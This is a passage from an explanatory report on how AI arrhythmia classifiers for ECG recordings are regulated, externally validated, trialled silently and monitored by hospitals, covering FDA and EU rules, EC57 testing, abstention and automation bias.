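The second recommendation is stricter than an inter-patient split because it keeps whole databases apart. It still can't fully prevent tuning to MIT-BIH, since developers often borrow designs that scored well on it. Read literally, the third recommendation would exclude MIT-BIH because two cardiologists labelled it, but the FDA accepts databases named in the EC57 testing standard without requiring further evidence of their quality.

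According to the FDA guidance, most arrhythmia detectors don't need clinical studies. The agency may ask for clinical data if a device has a new design, new technology or a new intended use. In 2003, most detectors compared beats with templates or grouped them by measured features, so a neural network would likely have prompted such a request. Now that the FDA has cleared several networks, a maker can use one of them as its predicate. VitalConnect did this with DeepRhythmAI, although its own software reads one lead and the earlier version of DeepRhythmAI read two.

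The guidance also lists incorrect detection of pacing pulses as a risk, but it doesn't recommend a minimum number of paced patients.

### The September 2026 order does not cover arrhythmias

*FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that such software is in Class II. FDA's *CDRH New* lists the order (Federal Register document 2026-18612) as "Classification of the Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software". The order took effect on September 11, 2026, but the classification had applied since August 2023, when the FDA authorised Viz HCM, a program that looks for signs of thickened heart muscle.

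Arrhythmia classifiers don't fall under this order. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* states that software of this type is not intended to identify or detect arrhythmias. The special controls that the FDA set in 2023 are still worth reading, because they are much closer to an external validation than the 2003 guidance is. They require the maker to:

- test on real-world data from representative patients, independent of the development data;
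- include at least three geographically diverse sites, none of which supplied training data;
- include enough cases to give confidence intervals for important subgroups, such as patients with other illnesses and users of different recorders;
- describe how experts settled the reference labels;
- justify the pass marks by the risks of follow-up testing;
- report results for each site, demographic group and recording system;
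- check the software for hazards, including the effects of different recorders, and study whether users misread its output;
- state in the labelling which recorders and patients it was tested on, where it may perform worse, and that a negative result doesn't rule out disease.

Viz HCM was tested at only three hospitals, all in Massachusetts, with two in the Boston area and one in Salem. Its sensitivity was 68.4% overall, and 73.9%, 70.1% and 57.5% at the individual hospitals. The overall figure alone would not show how much lower sensitivity was at the third hospital, but the FDA requires results to be reported for each site.

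Oddly, the FDA requires testing at three new sites for software that only suggests further tests for heart disease, but not for software that reports ventricular tachycardia. This is probably because arrhythmia detectors are an old device type with many predicates, while the FDA wrote the newer rule with machine learning in mind.

### What EC57 and IEC 60601-2-47 prescribe

ANSI/AAMI EC57 is the AAMI testing standard introduced at the start of this report. IEC 60601-2-47 is the international standard for Holter systems, and covers electrical safety and recording quality as well as algorithms. Both describe how to test on the same public databases:

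| Database | Recordings | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association (AHA) | 80 | Ventricular beats and runs |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 48 | Beats, runs and atrial fibrillation |
| Noise Stress Test | 12 | Performance in noisy recordings |
| Creighton University | 35 | Ventricular fibrillation |
| European ST-T | 90 | Changes in the ST segment, the line between the QRS complex and the T wave |

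Scoring starts five minutes into each recording, so that the algorithm can first learn what is normal for the patient. A half-hour MIT-BIH recording therefore supplies 25 minutes of test data.

A program then pairs the classifier's beats with the reference beats if their marks are within 150 milliseconds of each other. If the reference mark is at 10.00 seconds, any mark from 9.85 to 10.15 counts as a match. A mark at 10.20 counts as both a missed beat and a false detection. The program compares the labels of the matched beats and calculates sensitivity and PPV for QRS complexes and ventricular beats, and for supraventricular beats if the device reports them. It also scores consecutive ectopic beats as runs. For atrial fibrillation and ventricular fibrillation, the standards call for results by episode and by duration.

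EC57 doesn't count it as a false positive when a classifier labels a fusion beat (F) as ventricular (V), so results can be hard to compare between papers that follow this rule and papers that don't. DS2, the usual MIT-BIH test set, has 3,221 V beats and 388 F beats. A classifier that labelled all of them V and made no other mistakes would have a PPV for class V of 100% under EC57, but 89% if the F beats were counted as errors.

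EC57 asks for a table with one row per recording and for two kinds of summary. The gross result pools all the beats, while the average gives every recording equal weight. The difference is huge for the S beats in DS2, because recording 232 has three quarters of them:

| Classifier | Gross sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every S beat in recording 232 and none in the other 15 | 75% | 6% |
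| Finds none in recording 232 and all in the other 15 | 25% | 94% |

An assessor who receives only the gross figure should ask for the full table, which a maker that followed EC57 will already have.

Neither standard sets a pass mark for the classifier's accuracy. Innolitics' *MONEBO AUTOMATIC ARRHYTHMIA DETECTION SOFTWARE LIBRARY, VERSION 1* shows what the FDA has accepted in the past. Monebo sells ECG analysis software that other manufacturers build into their products. These are the results for its first library:

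| Measure | AHA | MIT-BIH | Noise Stress Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, QRS complexes | 99.56% | 99.45% | 91.56% |
| PPV, QRS complexes | 99.9% | 99.45% | 85.66% |
| Sensitivity, ventricular beats | 82.49% | 87.03% | 81.79% |
| PPV, ventricular beats | 95.65% | 87.76% | 53.19% |

In the noisy recordings, nearly half of the beats that the software called ventricular were something else. This kind of figure is still useful to a buyer, and many newer summaries don't include it.

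The usual tests leave out recordings with paced beats. The standards also don't specify how developers should separate training patients from test patients, so a company could train a network on MIT-BIH, test it on the same recordings and still calculate every EC57 measure correctly. The FDA guidance rules this out for alarms, but a claim of "EC57 compliance" alone doesn't show that the test patients were separate from the training patients. The standards don't require a test on ECGs from the intended recorder either, and the databases have too few patients to test rarer arrhythmias such as third-degree heart block.

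### What the public summaries disclose

Innolitics' *VitalRhythm* reproduces one of the more informative summaries, for software that the FDA cleared in April 2025. The software analyses single-lead recordings from one patch, the VitalPatch. VitalConnect trained it on 23,587 patients from 354 American sites and tested it on 3,309 patients from seven other sites, whose data it kept entirely out of training.

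| Finding | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 421 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Second-degree heart block | 118 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 689 | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Ventricular tachycardia or run | 610 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Pause | 200 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

This test does well on several of the earlier steps. It used the recorder named in the intended use, on new patients from new sites. Each arrhythmia appeared in at least 118 patients, more than the 73 cases needed to estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within 5 percentage points. If the company froze the software beforehand, the test meets the definition of an external validation.

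VitalRhythm's scores are so high that it matters how the test recordings were chosen. Ventricular tachycardia or a run occurred in 18% of the test patients. Johnson and colleagues found ventricular tachycardia in 0.7% of their patients, but counted only episodes of at least ten seconds. At a prevalence of 0.7%, VitalRhythm's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 88%, still far above DeepRhythmAI's 27.2%. Easier recordings could explain part of the gap. The Innolitics copy doesn't describe how the company chose the 7,553 datasets, how many experts labelled them or whether those experts saw the software's output.

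It also gives no confidence intervals and no separate figures for bundle branch block, which caused many of xECG's false alarms. The company found no significant differences by age, sex, race, ethnicity, body mass index, recording length or site, but that doesn't show the groups had equal results. The patch's ECG and heart rate functions are not intended for people with pacemakers.

Other summaries are much less detailed. According to Innolitics, Medicalgorithmics tested the single-lead version of DeepRhythmAI on a proprietary database with "a large number of recordings". The software met its requirements, but the summary's description of the test doesn't include the number of patients or the accuracy. A buyer can learn far more from Johnson and colleagues' study, but it covers only the two-lead version.

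The FDA summary for AccurECG 2.0, which the agency cleared in December 2025, compares it with AccurECG 1.3. AccurKardia had moved the software from Windows to Linux and rewritten it in Python. For every measurement, the confidence interval for the difference between versions was within a margin set in advance. This indicates that the new version performs about as well as the old one, but the summary gives neither the margin nor the accuracy of either version.

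Repeated comparisons of this kind can also allow performance to decline slowly. If each version's sensitivity may be up to two percentage points below its predecessor's, sensitivity could fall by ten points over five updates even though every version passed. Also comparing each version with a fixed pass mark would prevent this.

*AccurKardia Secures Second FDA Clearance for AccurECG 2.0 to Tackle Cardiac Backlogs* (Pennic, 2026) describes AccurECG as reading data from any ECG hardware, including patches, and identifying 13 rhythms with 99% accuracy. The FDA summary limits it to lead II recordings made with wet electrodes, lasting 10 to 32.9 seconds and sampled 200 to 1,000 times a second. Some patches take only 125 samples a second, below that range. An assessor should therefore compare every advertised claim with the FDA summary and ask which test produced the 99% figure.

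Announcements of the newest clearances mainly cover the product and the company. Hodson (2026) reports that the FDA cleared Monebo's Kinetic Software Library (K260640) in October 2026, but gives no test results. In November, the Belfast company PulseAI (2026) announced clearance of its arrhythmia software for wearables. *FDA Clears AI to Fix Wearable ECG Flaws* (Yesil, 2026) cites a prospective study in which PulseAI's network produced 92% fewer inconclusive readings than the Apple Watch's algorithm and was more sensitive for atrial fibrillation.

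Reducing inconclusive readings helps only if the additional results are correct. In Apple's study, 37 of the 277 people in atrial fibrillation got no usable result. A 92% reduction would leave about three people without one. If the other 34 results were all correct, sensitivity among the 277 would rise from 85.2% to 97.5%. If they were all wrong, sensitivity would stay at 85.2%, and 34 people would be falsely reassured instead of being asked to try again.

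### Changing the software after clearance

A significant change to a cleared classifier normally needs a new 510(k), but the maker can make the change without one if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has reviewed in advance. The plan describes each intended change, how the maker will test it and what harm it could do. In June 2026, the FDA created a Class II category for radiology software, and the category's definition includes such a plan (FDA, 2026).

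Public records sometimes conflict on whether a product has a predetermined change control plan. AliveCor's Corvair Monza, an ECG analysis program, received clearance in January 2026. Innolitics describes a plan that lets the company retrain the network without changing its structure, but the FDA database entry for the same clearance lists "No" under "Predetermined Change Control Plan Authorized". A hospital should ask the company for the clearance letter, because a plan would allow the network to change under the same name and clearance number.

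The plan should also specify the test data for each update. Adding new patients each time would make it harder for the company to tune the product gradually to one test set.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs is Class IIb if a change in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger, as with a bedside arrhythmia alarm. Products in all these classes need approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to audit manufacturers, before they get a CE mark.

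The maker must also write a clinical evaluation. European guidance divides it into three parts: whether the finding is linked to the patient's condition, whether the software processes the ECG correctly, and whether its output is accurate in the intended patients. External validation belongs in the third part, but the regulation doesn't require a specific number of hospitals or patients. Devices with certificates under the older directives can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if they meet certain conditions. A CE mark may therefore be based on an assessment under those directives.

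European buyers often have less public evidence than American ones. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, so hospitals have to ask the maker for the clinical evaluation of most arrhythmia software.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for medical AI that a notified body must assess. Its "high-risk" rules require training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and suited to the place and setting of use. Buyers can cite this when asking for results from hospitals like their own. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 in November 2025, and proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices that December. Anyone planning a European launch should check the current consolidated text for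 the date and requirements in force.

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. It also accepts CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements, and many classifiers therefore enter British hospitals on the evidence used to obtain their CE mark. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

### Checklists for reading a validation report

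Three checklists help an assessor read a published evaluation of a classifier. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what authors should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model. STARD-AI (2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and usually suits an arrhythmia classifier better. PROBAST+AI (2025) is for judging whether a study's design could have distorted its results.

Good reporting doesn't make a test sound. A paper could state openly that it split the beats at random and satisfy a reporting checklist, yet its scores would be useless for predicting performance on new patients. PROBAST+AI addresses this by asking about four parts of a study. For an arrhythmia classifier, the main points to check are:

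| Part of the study | What to check | Example from an earlier section |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data | Did all patients come from the intended setting? | Apple compared people in persistent atrial fibrillation with mostly healthy people |
| Predictors, here the ECG | Does the test use the signal available in practice? | Many MIT-BIH tests take R peaks from the annotations |
| Outcome, here the labels | Did experts label the ECGs without help from the classifier? | Johnson and colleagues' panels saw DeepRhythmAI's beat marks |
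| Analysis | Do the intervals allow for many beats from one patient? | DS2 has 49,712 beats but only 22 recordings |

A problem in one row doesn't always invalidate a study. For example, the panels in the DeepRhythmAI study could correct the marks, so the error may be small. A random split by beat is much more serious, and careful work in the other rows can't make up for it.

### Should external validation be mandatory?

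Supporters of the current system argue that arrhythmia detection is a mature technology. According to Hodson, Monebo has developed ECG software since 2002, and the chains of predicates behind 51 later clearances lead back to its libraries. Requiring a new clinical study for each clearance would add cost and delay, particularly for small companies. FDA policy is to ask for the least burdensome evidence that answers the question. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) report in *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* that the agency presented two guidance documents in early 2026 as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation". In radiology, the FDA (2025) asked for comments on a petition to exempt several kinds of AI software from 510(k) review.

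Delaying a network's approval can also harm patients. In the DeepRhythmAI study, technicians missed 41 more arrhythmias per 1,000 patients than the network did. If those rates held elsewhere, and technicians read 100,000 patients' recordings while a similar network was kept off the market, they would miss about 4,100 more arrhythmias than the network would have.

Critics mainly argue that a device's performance is known only if someone has run a large validation. Similarity to previously cleared devices (predicates) is weak evidence for a new neural network, because each network learns from its own data and can fail in its own way. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) reports that 226 of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices (43%) had no published clinical validation. Some of the companies may have run tests, but hospitals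 can't evaluate unpublished results.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that 60 of 950 devices had a total of 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were recalled more often. This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because the companies and products also differed in other ways. The study covers all medical AI, most of it for radiology, so it doesn't give a failure rate for arrhythmia software.

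Speed is a strong reason not to make every maker recruit thousands of new patients, but a much weaker reason not to require tests on stored recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data. VitalConnect ran such tests at seven sites without a new clinical study, and the FDA already requires three such sites for software that flags other heart conditions. It seems reasonable to extend that rule to arrhythmia classifiers and to require published results for each site and arrhythmia. For rare arrhythmias, hospitals could pool their recordings, and the FDA could clear the software only for arrhythmias with enough cases.

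## Deciding on deployment and monitoring the classifier in use

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a classifier, but each hospital has to decide whether to use it on its own patients. An assurance case, or safety case, sets out the reasons for that decision. It divides one claim about safety into smaller claims and ties each to evidence, so a doctor who disagrees with the decision can point to the claim that looks weak.

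Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, explain how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. Their method comes from the University of York and has six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet.
2. Requirements: turn these into something measurable, such as a minimum sensitivity.
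3. Data: show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: train the model and record the choices made along the way.
5. Verification: test the model on data kept out of training, independently of its development.
6. Deployment: install the model in the real system, test it there and monitor it in use.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a test fails. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's automatic pedestrian brake, AMLAS produces 34 pieces of evidence. For an ECG classifier, the maker would have to supply most of these.

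AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. If a hospital sets a minimum sensitivity too low to protect its patients, even a perfect AMLAS safety case will show only that the classifier meets that inadequate minimum.

### An assurance case for an invented classifier

Suppose a hospital makes 400 day-long Holter recordings a month and wants a classifier to mark atrial fibrillation that lasts at least 30 seconds. A technician will check every marked stretch, and a cardiologist will sign the report. The existing software will keep searching for all other arrhythmias. The top claim is that the classifier finds at least 90% of the hospital's adult patients with atrial fibrillation, and that technicians remove its false findings before the report goes out.

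| Sub-claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier works on unseen patients | It found 240 of 250 patients with atrial fibrillation at three hospitals that supplied no training data (96%, lower limit 93%) | Little, if the patients are similar |
| It works with this hospital's recorder | All three hospitals used another model | Any result from this recorder |
| It works in paced patients | Results from 12 patients | Enough patients to judge |
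| Technicians remove its false findings | In the maker's usability test, technicians rejected 45 of 50 | Results from this hospital's staff at their normal workload |

The hospital can't deploy the classifier without evidence that it works with the hospital's recorder. Excluding some patients wouldn't help, because every patient would wear the untested recorder. The hospital has to buy the recorder model that was tested or collect evidence on its own model.

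Until the maker has properly tested the classifier on paced patients, the hospital can restrict its use to patients without pacemakers. If 8% of the hospital's patients have pacemakers, technicians would read 32 of the 400 monthly recordings the old way, and the classifier would read the other 368. During the restriction, booking staff have to identify the patients with pacemakers, and someone should count the paced recordings that still reach the classifier.

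### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on live recordings, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. If nobody changes the classifier beforehand, the trial is also an external validation on the hospital's own recorder, which the invented case lacks.

A silent trial can expose a complete failure before it harms anyone. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when it ran silently on new patients. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets. A Holter classifier could fail in the same way if the hospital's system exports voltages in different units from those in its training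 data.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported AUC, PPV and similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's output against a clinical diagnosis made on site. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* suggests also recording delays, missing data and how often the model is run on patients it doesn't support.

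The trial should run until it has collected enough true cases. If 10% of the 368 monthly recordings contain atrial fibrillation, the hypothetical hospital will collect about 110 cases in three months. The classifier can miss at most four of them if the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is to stay above 90%. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 98% would pass this test 93% of the time, but one with 95% would pass only 35% of the time. A hospital that would accept a sensitivity of 95% therefore needs a longer trial.

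**What to compare.** The trial compares the classifier's output with the report that the hospital produces in the usual way. After 1,104 recordings, the result might be:

| | Usual report: atrial fibrillation | Usual report: none |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: atrial fibrillation | 98 | 34 |
| Classifier: none | 6 | 966 |

Two cardiologists who didn't write the original reports read the 40 disputed recordings separately, without knowing which method found what. A third settles any disagreement between them. The cardiologists should also confirm the 98 cases that both methods found. Suppose all 98 are correct, along with eight of the classifier's 34 extra findings and four of the usual reports' six. The classifier has then found 106 of the 110 confirmed cases, and the usual reports 102.

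Both methods may have missed the same patients, so the cardiologists should also read a random 300 of the 966 recordings in which neither found anything. Even if all 300 are clear, up to about eight cases could remain among the other 666. Eight missed cases would lower the classifier's sensitivity from 96% to 90%, and the assurance case should give both figures.

Before the first recording, the protocol should set out when the trial will stop. Here, the trial fails at the fifth confirmed miss. It also stops if the software returns no result for more than 10% of recordings in the first two weeks, which would suggest a technical fault. If the maker then changes the classifier, the count restarts from zero.

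The cardiologists should read disputed recordings every week. When they confirm atrial fibrillation that the usual report missed, they must tell the patient's doctor. Telling the doctor doesn't distort the result, because the classifier's answer is already on file.

British hospitals have used this approach for other medical AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in which staff ran the system with its output hidden and used the results to choose its settings. They also included the results in a safety case under DCB0160, an English standard for organisations that deploy health software.

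A silent trial can't show how technicians respond to the classifier, because they never see its output. The hospital should therefore have a second reader check every recording for the first few weeks of live use.

### When the classifier should refuse

A classifier that must label every recording will label even those in which a cardiologist could not see a heartbeat. Three kinds of check can determine when it should abstain.

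The simplest check is for signal quality, and it typically tests whether the program can find R peaks consistently. How much signal is rejected depends heavily on what the wearer is doing. *Activity Type Effects Signal Quality in Electrocardiogram Devices* tested several recorders and rejected 11.4% of the signal during treadmill walking, 29.9% during circuit training and 40.4% on an obstacle course.

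An average refusal rate can also hide a few patients whose recordings failed almost completely. In *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, 115 of 1,039 recordings had unreadable sections, totaling 92.9 hours. Six recordings with failed leads or poor skin contact accounted for 58.6 of those hours. Those six patients probably need a new recording, while the others may have lost only a few minutes.

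A hospital can take steps to improve poor signals. *Telephone training to improve ECG quality in remote screening for atrial fibrillation* describes a programme in which people recorded their own ECGs at home. Its software tagged 3.7% of 1.13 million ECGs as poor. Participants qualified for a training call if at least a quarter of their ECGs were poor at any time from day 4 to day 10.

The second kind of check is an uncertainty score. A classifier's own highest score is the easiest to use, but networks can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar data. Another method is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, use the entropy of a probability *p*,

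h(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 0.5. Their score is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the separate entropies. If three networks give atrial fibrillation probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average probability is 0.5 and the score is 0.69 − 0.45 = 0.24 or so. If all three give 0.5, the score is zero. The score therefore measures disagreement and can miss a recording that all the networks find equally ambiguous.

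The third kind of check looks for recordings unlike those in the training data. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, trained a separate network to place familiar ECGs close to a fixed point, so that a greater distance from the point indicates an unfamiliar ECG. It detected very noisy recordings with an AUC of 0.992, but diseases left out of training with an AUC of only 0.68 to 0.80. Such a filter would detect noise well but miss many patients with conditions absent from the classifier's training data.

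The same group's 2026 study put a filter of this kind in front of a classifier and raised the share of correctly handled recordings by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points. A hospital should expect a smaller gain. Part of the improvement came from the scoring, which counted noisy recordings and unseen diseases as correct only if the system rejected them, so a classifier without a filter was bound to fail on all of them. The researchers also picked the rejection threshold that worked best on the test data.

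### What refusing does to accuracy

Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 recordings. It mislabels 2% of the 700 easiest, 10% of the next 200 and 40% of the hardest 100, and its uncertainty score sorts the recordings perfectly into these groups.

| Refused | Labelled | Wrong labels | Accuracy of the labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 74 | 92.6% | 926 |
| Hardest 100 | 900 | 34 | 96.2% | 866 |
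| Hardest 300 | 700 | 14 | 98.0% | 686 |

Accuracy rises by more than five points without any improvement in the classifier. But the last column shows that the classifier correctly labels 240 fewer patients, and technicians have to read 300 more recordings.

A maker can therefore reach almost any accuracy by refusing enough recordings. Lim and colleagues controlled for this by making every refusal rule reject the same number of ECG segments. Their own rule had the lowest error rate in all twelve tests, but the best alternative's error rate was only 2.7% to 10.9% higher in relative terms. The strongest competitor was a simple confidence rule, so a buyer should ask how a maker's method compares with such a rule at the same refusal rate.

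Refusals may also fall disproportionately on one group of patients. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 people have bundle branch block, and 48 of them are among the 100 refused. The overall refusal rate is 10%, but it is 60% for people with bundle branch block and under 6% for everyone else. The accuracy figure for the group could still look excellent, because it covers only the group's 32 easiest recordings. Refusal rates therefore need the same breakdown as sensitivity, at least by age, bundle branch block, pacing and recorder.

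A person must review any recording that the classifier rejects. The recording may be noisy because of a loose electrode, but it may also look unfamiliar because the patient has a rare and dangerous rhythm.

### What human review catches

At the invented hospital, a technician sees only the stretches that the classifier marked, so they can reject a false finding but cannot notice a missed one. Both kinds of error are common in automatic readings. Of the 193 misread ECGs that Kraik and colleagues analysed, 58% had a missed finding and 57% had a false one, so some had both.

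Doctors who review ECG software's findings often fail to correct false ones. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined Swedish primary care, where the software had wrongly reported one of these rhythms in 89 of 988 patients. The doctors left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding.

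Pacemaker statements need especially careful review. In the study of 159,630 ECGs by Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, physicians deleted the GE software's pacemaker terms 58.2% of the time. They deleted "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" from 90.3% of the reports that contained it. They also added "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1,826 reports, although the published percentage would correspond to 5,700 if it applied to all reports.

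On average, a computer reading helps people interpret ECGs. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), 892 health workers and students read 30 ECGs without a computer reading and then the same 30 with one. Accuracy rose by 15.1%, and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone was seeing the ECGs for the second time.

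A wrong computer reading can make clinicians less accurate. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues asked 15 trainee cardiologists and 15 trainees from other specialties to read 100 ECGs under three conditions. In one condition, each ECG came with a single suggested diagnosis, and half of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The cardiology trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong suggestions and the other trainees accepted 42.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). According to *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), which appears to analyse the same readings, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by 43% in the cardiology trainees and 59% in the others.

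Recent studies in other fields mostly support the idea that less expert readers are easier to mislead:

- In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, published in 2025, advice that was right 86% of the time improved diagnosis of ear infections overall. Medical students followed wrong advice most often, and the least experienced doctors came next.
- *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correctly rated mammograms from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.
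- Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a study of what happens when the AI misses something. In those cases, radiologists working alone had 32% higher sensitivity than those using the AI.

The mammogram results are the most relevant to Holter work because they show that wrong advice can mislead even experts, and that a false "nothing found" can mislead readers too. But the experiments contained far more wrong advice than a good classifier would give, and readers might become either more suspicious or less attentive when errors are rare.

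Chiu and colleagues found that, in everyday practice, the share of computer reports that physicians changed didn't rise or fall steadily with experience. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. These figures don't show which group was most accurate, because changing a report doesn't necessarily improve it.

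Offering several possible diagnoses might reduce the effect. In one part of Novotny and colleagues' experiment, the trainees chose from four suggestions, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.4 times as high as with no suggestions. However, one of the four was always right, which no classifier can guarantee, and this part always came last.

A more dependable measure is to have the technician record a finding before seeing the classifier's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing the reader's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The hospital can then count how often the classifier's result led technicians to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer. Doing this for every recording would take up most of the time the classifier saves, but a random sample is enough.

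### What to watch each month

Good results in the silent trial can go out of date as patients, staff and recorders change. The hospital should review four figures every month:

| Figure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Recordings with each label | Different patients, a changed recorder or a fault in the classifier |
| Findings that technicians override | More false findings if it rises; fewer false findings or less careful review if it falls |
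| Refusals, by subgroup | Loose electrodes, a new recorder or a new kind of patient |
| Misses found in a blind audit | Lower sensitivity |

The override rate is the hardest measure to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to find blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year, perhaps because they had learned when to trust it or because they had stopped checking.

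At the hospital studied by Chiu and colleagues, physicians changed 42.2% of computer reports in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023, as newer versions of the software came into use. But the rate rose from 30.9% in 2013–14 to 47.6% in 2015–16, when most ECGs were already being read by a newer version. Only rereading a sample of accepted and rejected findings can show whether a lower rate reflects better software or a change in physicians' habits.

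Some variation from month to month is just chance, and control limits show how much to expect. In the invented silent trial, the classifier marked atrial fibrillation in 132 of 1,104 recordings, or 12%. With 368 recordings a month, the expected number is 44, and the usual limits are three standard deviations either side:

44 ± 3 × √(368 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 44 ± 19.

The hospital should therefore investigate any month with fewer than 26 or more than 62 marked recordings. If a new filter made the classifier mark 80 recordings a month, the hospital would notice within the first month.

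These limits are poor at detecting missed arrhythmias. If sensitivity fell from 96% to 80%, the classifier would miss about six more patients a month, but the expected number of marked recordings would fall only from 44 to 38. The count would drop below the lower limit in about one month in 70.

A blind audit can detect a fall in sensitivity much sooner. Each month, a reader checks 50 recordings in which the classifier found no atrial fibrillation. The hospital mixes in some recordings that the classifier marked as atrial fibrillation and removes all the marks, so that the reader can't assume every recording is negative. Over six months, the reader would find on average one or two misses among 300 negative recordings if sensitivity were still 96%, and about seven if it had fallen to 80%. Starting an investigation at four misses would catch the fall about 90% of the time, with a 5% chance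 of a false alarm. These figures assume that the reader overlooks nothing.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt or retire AI models in routine practice, so hospitals can't yet learn much from one another's experience.

### Changes to the recorder or the software

Hawkins and colleagues require a system to check while it is running that the assumptions behind its safety case still hold. Their example is a self-driving car that returns control to the driver when it gets too dark for its pedestrian detector. In a Holter laboratory, a firmware update can change a recorder's filter, so the software should read the recorder model and firmware version from every file and refuse any combination that the hospital hasn't approved.

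The hospital can't test new recorder firmware on old recordings, because they have already passed through the old filter. It could instead have 30 volunteers wear two recorders at once, one with the old firmware and one with the new, and compare the classifier's labels. Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest change, so the hospital should also double the size of the blind audit for the next few months.

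The stored recordings from the silent trial are ideal for testing an update to the classifier. The hospital runs the new version on all 1,104, and the cardiologists read only those whose label has changed and whose correct label isn't already known. Suppose the new version removes 20 of the 26 false findings but misses five patients whom the old one found. It is more accurate overall, but it misses nine of 110 patients and so fails the original test, which allowed only four misses.

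The hospital shouldn't give these recordings to the maker, who could then tune the next version to them. It should also add recent recordings every year. Hawkins and colleagues apply the whole deployment stage to every update, including the integration tests and the written argument.

### Who is responsible

Neither the maker nor the hospital can spot every problem alone. The maker knows what data the classifier was trained on, what changed in each version and which faults other hospitals have reported, while the hospital knows which recorders it uses, which findings its technicians rejected and what happened to the patients. A single miss in a patient with an unusual heartbeat looks like bad luck to one hospital, but the maker might recognise a pattern if 20 hospitals reported the same thing.

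NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends that the maker and the hospital clearly divide responsibility for integration, monitoring and changes. It also recommends asking for clear evidence if a maker says it can monitor safety without the hospital's input.

For the invented classifier, a sensible contract would divide the work like this:

| Task | Maker | Hospital |
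|---|---|---|
| Updates | Announces each one in advance and lists what changed | Tests it before use |
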